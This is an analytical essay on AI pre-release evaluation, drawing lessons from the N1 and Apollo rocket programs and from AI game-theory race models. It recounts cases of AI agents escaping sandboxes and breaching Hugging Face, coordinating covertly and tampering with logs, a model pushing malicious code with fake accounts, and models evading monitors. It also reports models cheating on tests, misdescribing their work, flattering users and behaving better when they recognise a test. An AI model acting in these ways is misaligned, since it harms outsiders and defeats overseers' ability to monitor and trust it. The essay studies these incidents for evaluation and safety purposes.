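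The last defense is that a company can repair a model after release, which NASA could not do with a rocket in flight. The company can tighten a filter, add monitoring or restore the previous version within a day or so. This works well for common, obvious faults but badly for rare, severe ones, because withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack or take back instructions that someone has already copied.

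### Two models from November 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out eight days apart. An outside tester of each model has published dates, which allow a more precise comparison than the anonymous complaints do. The table draws on SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), METR's summary for Anthropic's system card (2026), and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

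| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 17 November | 9 November |
| Outside tester | SecureBio, on biology | METR, on automating AI research |
| Timing | Access 22 days before release; final report 4 days before | Observations dated 47 days before release |
| Version tested | One checkpoint with several sets of safeguards, including launch candidates | An early snapshot |
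| Access | Variants with and without safeguards | The model through an API, plus information from Anthropic |
| Developer's influence | Advice on getting the model's best performance | Review and editing of METR's summary |
| A limit of the tests | Another group's laboratory test was a simulation with harmless organisms | METR's fuller assessment, with much more internal information, came later |

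SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. It tested the model on five sets of biology questions, two kinds of longer task and a series of hazardous requests, and its virologists also questioned the model by hand. On a virology test, the model scored about 61 percent on the questions it did not refuse; the expert baseline for the test is 21.6 percent.

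Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio got its most useful result by asking the model to help evade that screening. With the biological filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

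Variants with full safeguards had blocked these requests from the start, so the fault would have mattered only if someone got past the filters or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. Still, outside testing should work this way. SecureBio found the weakness within days, OpenAI fixed it, and SecureBio checked the fix before release, which the UK institute had been unable to do for GPT-5.5. The refusal rate rose from almost zero to 100 percent in under three weeks, which also shows how risky it is to rely on results from a different version.

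METR's work on Mythos 5.2 came much earlier. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release and 22 days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1. Anthropic was therefore showing its next model to an outside tester within about three weeks of releasing the last one, which supports the claim that testing starts early. The date marks when METR reached its conclusions, so it does not show how long the work took.

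METR judged the model a substantial improvement on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based the first conclusion mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview. SecureBio started later than METR and had less time before release, but it ran a wider range of tests in its field and depended less on what the developer told it. By November METR had also finished a broader assessment of how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information.

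Neither case fits the claim that testers get only a few days, although SecureBio had to produce its first findings in four days. Two organizations are too few to show that the complaints to Axios were out of date. A company is also more likely to look good when the testers had enough access to publish a full report.

Turner describes an outside evaluation by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's alignment. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment tests by both the UK institute and Apollo Research, but Apollo's part takes up less than a page, so a list of outside testers is a poor guide to how much each one did.

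OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 also led to a change before release. According to Mowshowitz, the company found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor in some tests, and showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough if a model were seriously misaligned, but credits the company for reporting these results plainly.

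Companies save more time by building on their earlier assessments. Three of the eight recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page are addenda to older system cards. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic presents the alignment risk update in its Mythos 5.2 card as a "delta", or a description of what has changed.

This does not have to mean less testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, much like a full card. The risk is that evaluators focus on the parts they know have changed and miss a problem the change causes elsewhere.

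### When more days would help

If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, an evaluation of 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of catching it, whether the evaluation takes a day or a month. With 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's coding simulation, the chance is above 99 percent. A developer with enough computers can run all of them side by side in a short time, but an outside tester whose requests are capped can cover far fewer in the same week.

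Other work has to happen in order. A red team learns from one failed attack how to design the next. The developer then needs time to fix what the team finds, and the team has to attack the fixed version. Faster computers shorten some of these steps, but people still have to understand each result before choosing the next step. If the newspaper's figures for GPT-4 are right, its testers had time for many such rounds, while a tester with less than a week may get only one.

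The calculation also assumes that the tasks could trigger the dangerous behavior and that someone would recognize it. Coding tasks will not reveal that a model flatters people who ask it for personal advice, however many are run. OpenAI encountered this problem two weeks after the Financial Times article.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

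According to OpenAI's later account of what it had missed, its engineers normally test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model before release. The changes in this update included better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed. It had also seen some cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but no evidence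 of a broad effect.

The combined model did get tested before release, so this was not a case of checking parts and never the whole.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Each change separately | Looked beneficial |
| Offline evaluations of the combined model | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
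| Evaluation for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the checks before release.

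One measure in the A/B test was how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to seek. A model that had learned to please people could therefore do well in the test because of that fault. A larger or longer test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The model had scored well, but a few expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI's managers decided to release it, mainly because the users who had tried it responded well. The company later described the decision as "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to the expert testers.

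OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night engineers reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, 28 April, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The developers are right that they can reverse a mistake quickly, but for several days the model had been giving bad advice to people who may have acted on it.

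Race pressure probably did not cause the failure. OpenAI does not mention a rival, a deadline or a shortage of testing time in its account, though a company would have little reason to volunteer any of these. Hurry may have made managers less willing to hold back an update over a vague feeling that something was wrong. But running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good scores, whereas a short evaluation for sycophancy might have caught the problem.

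Most of the remedies OpenAI announced broaden its testing or give the results more weight in release decisions, rather than making testing longer. It began adding a sycophancy evaluation to its release process, and it promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also considered letting volunteers try some updates first, which would add time. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the update to be minor.

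## Which lessons from rockets apply to AI evaluation

Repeatedly firing the N1's engines one at a time could not show engineers how 30 of them would behave together. Similarly, OpenAI could have tested its flattering GPT‑4o update for another month without finding the fault. But AI models differ from rockets in that developers can copy them, change them after release and sometimes withdraw them, and a model may recognize that it is being tested.

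### What counts as the whole system

A complete N1 was easy to define as everything that left the pad, plus the equipment and crews that launched it. An AI model also rarely works alone. People use it with standing instructions from the developer, tools such as a web browser, filters that block some requests, and monitoring software. The users are part of the system too, because what the model does depends on what they ask. Testing a checkpoint on its own is therefore a bit like firing a single engine instead of testing the whole rocket.

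OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates how much the parts around a model can matter. After its models broke into another company's computers during a test in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the systems around it while working on hacking tasks. Adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and the software that normally runs the model could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Testers who saw only the bare model would have greatly overestimated the danger in ordinary use. Testers can also underestimate the danger if people give a model tools or permissions that it did not have in the tests.

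Testing a model without its safeguards is still worthwhile, in case someone gets past them. In a similar test, NASA loaded a Saturn V second stage until it broke. This measured the stage's strength but could not show whether the complete rocket would fly.

The comparison with rockets is weaker once an AI system is in use. NASA could settle the design of a Saturn V and test it before launch. An AI developer keeps adjusting filters and instructions after release, and customers connect the model to their own tools, so testing before release can't cover every version of the system that people will use. The nearest equivalent is to repeat the main tests after every important change, which costs far less for software than for rockets.

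### Release as a test flight

People who favor quick release can argue that the public finds faults no laboratory would, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. An evaluation of 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's coding simulation, would have about a 5 percent chance of revealing the fault. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 70 times a day.

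But each of those 70 cases could hurt someone who never agreed to take part in a test. When the second N1 exploded, nobody was hurt, because the range had evacuated the area. An AI company can't evacuate the public before it releases a model, so release is a terrible way to find out that the model will help someone make a biological weapon.

Which lessons apply depends largely on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Many companies keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on their own computers and let people send it requests over the internet, so they can change or withdraw it. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated the research model involved in the July breach, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

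Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model without its filters and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make people delete the old one. Launching a rocket is also irreversible, but a failed N1 crashed within minutes. People could go on using copies of a faulty model for years.

The contents of an integrated test should depend on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. While the model stays on the developer's computers, the complete system includes its safeguards. Once the developer publishes the weights, though, testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so they most need to test the model without them.

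Published models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked, investigated the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI adds that Hugging Face used open-source models. This benefit does not make publication any easier to reverse. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models in the breach, so developers of open models have little time to work out how to test for those abilities.

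### A safety test that reached outsiders

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking ability.

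In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into flawed software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it on agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks by themselves. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents got out, exchanged messages and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. The table is based on OpenAI's August account.

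| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the shared service; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking evaluations; agents regain internet access |
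| 10–12 July | Agents use exposed credentials, then break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Much of the trouble came from 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 percent were among these 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so further hacking could not have raised their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical."

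This cooperation closely resembles the N1's common-cause failures. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the breach independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. If each agent had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeded, but on average only about one would. If agents can share what they learn, one success may let all of them out. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they used the same internal service, much as the N1's engines depended on shared bundles of cable. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this.

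The Apollo 1 test and OpenAI's test both lacked protection that normal use would have had. NASA gave up the low cabin pressure used in orbit, and OpenAI gave up the safeguards its customers get. Both organizations also put too much trust in one precaution. NASA trusted that it had removed every source of ignition, and OpenAI trusted its sandbox, which it had tested and considered highly isolated.

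NASA and OpenAI each had another safeguard that did not cover the test. NASA's rescue team stood by only for tests listed as hazardous, and the Apollo 1 test was not on that list. OpenAI used programs to check agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

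NASA did not consider the Apollo 1 test hazardous, whereas OpenAI knew it was testing dangerous abilities and had built a sandbox for that reason. But OpenAI also had more direct warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that models were getting out of their test environments. A team had seen some of this behavior in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not realize what the agents had been doing. OpenAI does not mention a deadline, so it is unclear whether time pressure contributed to its decision to restart the tests within days. Nobody was hurt in the breach, but it affected outsiders who had no part in the test.

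The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident the same month. It was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with the model's hacking safeguards off, and had deliberately given the model internet access to match a real attacker's tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm. AISI sells no models, so commercial rivalry can hardly be the whole explanation. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in these tests at the time, so habit seems a better explanation than hurry, as it did for the oxygen in Apollo's cabin.

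AISI then paused its most dangerous hacking tests. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October. The Apollo 1 board had likewise asked managers to keep reviewing test safety.

Apollo also shows the danger of relying on lists of known hazards. In another AI test, which someone had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt triggered an alarm and did no damage. A reviewer who considered only how dangerous the model's abilities were might not have checked whether the task could be solved. OpenAI now says it is rewarding models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely.

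### When the model recognizes the test

A model may behave well because it recognizes the test, which a rocket engine cannot do. Ground conditions can still hide a fault in an engine, as they did with the Saturn V's igniter pipes, but those pipes broke once engineers ran them in a vacuum chamber. With AI, a newer model may recognize a test setup that the previous one did not.

On 2 December 2026 AISI published new findings on monitoring AI systems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being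 evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

Other results concern how much an observer can see. GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out the steps. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. AISI also told models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

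The 96 percent figure does not measure how much a model's behavior changes when it considers whether it is in a test, which matters more. The model can decide that it isn't in a test, or behave the same either way. There is little evidence on the size of the change. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's automated review linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

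peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a direct comparison, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. One added sentence, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. The experiment took only a couple of days and tested one sentence on one artificial task, so the numbers are tentative. Developers could easily run the same comparison on a much larger scale.

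If a gap that size is common, extra testing is worth much less than it seems. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks in ordinary use, but only a fifth as often when it recognizes a test. An evaluation of 54,000 tasks would then have about a 66 percent chance of catching the behavior, instead of more than 99 percent. If the model never does it when it recognizes a test, adding more tasks that it recognizes as tests will not help.

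Evaluators could use the time to make their tests harder to recognize. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, roughly as the vacuum chamber did for the igniter pipes. Apollo Research (2026) also wants outside testers to have access to a model's internals, so they can detect awareness of being tested that the model does not put into words. Apollo Research had run into test awareness by January 2026, when it received two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 two days apart. Ivanov, a contributor to an online forum, notes that it cited the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

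Bad behavior in a test is still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

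Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The reason could be better training or greater awareness of the test. Rocket engineers who fired a repaired engine successfully might still have wondered whether the repair would last, but they could rule out the possibility that the engine had recognized the test and changed its behavior.

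### How long a failure can stay hidden

The first N1 lost its engines 69 seconds after liftoff, and the failure was obvious to everyone at the launch site. But when an OpenAI agent left its first note for other agents on 12 May, it was another 69 days before the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the intruder and begun to contain it.

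People can also mistake a failure for a success. When Fable 5.2 took a set of tests for cheating, its answers looked so honest that peralice first suspected the graders of making mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

Once someone notices a failure, an AI model can be easier to investigate than a rocket. The N1's engineers had only radioed measurements and some wreckage, and they never agreed on why the pump in engine 8 exploded. OpenAI could read what its agents wrote as they worked, and so learned that many were pursuing a scoring rule that did not exist. But Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, and AISI's results suggest that written reasoning may become a less complete record.

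One of the independent investigators is more pessimistic, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." This personal forecast could prove right if models become better at hiding their actions than people are at monitoring them, or too gloomy if better monitoring catches many smaller incidents that would once have gone unnoticed.

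A company can at least test its monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check its claims about its monitors, such as whether they cover all internal use and would catch an agent that tried to evade them. Hobbhahn's organization, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Checking coverage would have been useful in July, when OpenAI had effective monitors but was not running them on the evaluation that went wrong. The N1's managers would have benefited from a similar check on KORD.

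### Testing before a company uses its own model

Hobbhahn wants testing to begin during training, not just before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer he co-wrote, made a related argument more than a year before the breach. It argued that the most advanced AI systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, so people need to pay attention to how companies govern this internal use.

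The breach is strong evidence for this view. The model that drove it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests before public release would not have covered it. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training, before the evaluation. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

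Developers have already accepted part of the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process that comes before internal deployment. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent triggers one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

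Rocket practice also supports Hobbhahn's position, since NASA tested parts and stages long before it had a complete Saturn V. But early tests can only supplement tests of the final model. Training continued after the snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR examined, which METR's later report calls "Model 3 Early."

NASA's unfinished engines could explode on the test stand, but an AI model can also escape its test environment and enter another organization's systems. The Hugging Face breach happened during the kind of internal testing that Hobbhahn wants companies to take more seriously, so testing earlier without better containment could make such accidents happen earlier. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help. But none would solve the underlying problem of building a secure container for something much smarter than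 its builders.

Chan's reply is a good reason not to rely on any one of these measures, but it doesn't justify testing later. A model that can escape during a test may also escape while doing ordinary work for the company, when people are less likely to be watching for it. Better precautions do take time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses rewards, on the models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

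### Whether three rocket programs can guide AI policy

The N1, the Saturn V and the Apollo spacecraft may be too few and too different from AI to guide its evaluation. Almost any rule can be made to fit three cases. The cases are also not independent, since two of them shared an agency, a budget and a deadline, and the third was their rival. And because people study these programs for how they ended, they are tempted to pick out the decisions that seem to explain the ending.

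Given this objection, the rocket records cannot show how many weeks of testing a model needs or how likely a rushed release is to cause harm. Adding more accidents would not help much without successes to compare them with.

A single case can still show that something is possible. On the first N1, a safety system shut down healthy engines, and before the Apollo 1 fire, experienced people failed to recognize that the test was dangerous. People planning an AI evaluation can use such cases to decide what to check, then look for the answer in evidence about AI. Some of that evidence now exists. OpenAI has measured how much a model's surroundings affect its behavior, and two organizations have had tests reach outsiders. But the AI record is also short, and much of it comes from the organizations whose tests went wrong.

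The comparison is most misleading about evaluation awareness, because nothing in the rocket programs resembled it. If Voskresenskiy had been given a stand for firing the first stage, he could have expected accurate results. A regulator who copied that lesson might require longer tests of the complete system, but a model that recognized those tests could still pass them all.

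## Can one company keep testing when its rivals do not?

A company that spends an extra month testing a model may see a rival release a similar one first. Many people in the industry conclude that waiting alone only gives the lead to a less careful company. Critics answer that every company can say this about its rivals and so excuse any shortcut.

### What waiting might cost

In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would do better by cooperating, but each gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does. American companies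 and officials also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives another reason for a careful company to stay near the front. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

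A company could use these arguments to justify too much risk. Suppose a careful company's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10 percent chance. The careful company could cut its precautions until its risk reached 9 percent and still claim that the world would be better off if it won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

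Falling behind may also make a company less careful later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified game were more likely to choose unsafe development if they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. No real disaster was at stake, so this is only modest evidence about companies, but it suggests that a company that waits once may find it harder to wait the next time.

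### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random | 0 to µ |
| µ | How much skill matters compared with skipping precautions | Above 0 |
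| s | A team's precautions | 0 (none) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. In the model, the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, which means no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

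Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. Team A happens to have a capability of 0.8 and Team B 0.5.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose the same level of precautions, s. A team that cuts its precautions by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by 0.01, so it loses 0.005 on average. The gain equals the loss at s = 0.5. Team A then wins by 0.3 to 0, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

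If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets s at half that capability. Team A chooses 0.4 and Team B chooses 0.25. Team A wins by 0.4 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If both capabilities are public, Team A knows that Team B could score 0.5 by dropping every precaution. Team B would be willing to do that because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Team A can therefore take precautions of only 0.3, the gap between the two capabilities, without falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If Team B's capability were only 0.1, Team A could take precautions of 0.7.

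### What changes the risk

The next table uses the model's formulas to average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Race | Chance of disaster: no capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

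More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

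Their most surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know where they stand in the race, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions. The table shows zero risk where teams take every available precaution, but only because the model assumes that doing so removes all risk.

µ is probably the most useful part of the model for a company deciding whether to finish a test. If skipping the test gains only a few days and the company is months ahead, it can wait without much risk to its lead. But with new versions arriving about ten weeks apart, a company could easily lose its lead during a month of testing. Running more evaluations at the same time would shorten the delay and reduce that risk.

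Losing is also more final in the model than it usually is, because the race ends when someone builds the first powerful AI. A real company that loses the lead on one release may regain it on the next.

### Models that leave room for restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a company at full speed. Once the leading company's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

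If that risk is low, the two companies race. If it is high enough, purely selfish companies hold back, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

In a simplified case, suppose two companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race, safety knowledge advances at half their racing speed, and the risk of disaster is constant once they get ahead of it. Slowing to the pace of safety knowledge would halve their growth to 10 percent. Both would prefer permanent restraint to permanent racing only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 percent a year. Even then, one of them might gain by pulling ahead alone. The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, so the public would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

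Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong about information. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a truce more tempting. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Companies that release several AI models a year can react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis seems a better guide to whether they should disclose their progress.

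*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing companies with the same companies under a common rule. In the main scenario, the racers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

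These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. The common rule is also far more drastic than a longer test. By the paper's formula, it cuts capability research from half of a company's computing power to less than 0.1 percent. Halving the research delays the final stage by only about four months, because the company's computing power keeps growing.

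Competition does not always weaken safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally makes those businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit. These results apply better to problems that customers notice, such as offensive answers, than to rare disasters that mostly hurt other people.

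### Promises with exceptions

In September 2023 AI companies began publishing frameworks that set out how they would test for and respond to severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and twelve had done so when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them. Some supporters of these promises had always seen them mainly as a path to regulation and had discussed escape clauses from early on.

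OpenAI added such a clause when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. First it has to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

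That reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with hacking from a rival's model, a company prevents less harm by blocking that help in its own. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because each new model can cause its own disaster. If two models each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent.

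OpenAI's conditions could also protect some testing, since the company can hardly judge the effect on overall risk without evidence. But OpenAI makes that judgment itself, just after a rival has released a powerful model. The clause also applies only after a rival's release, while much of the pressure to shorten a test comes earlier, from the fear that a rival will release a model soon.

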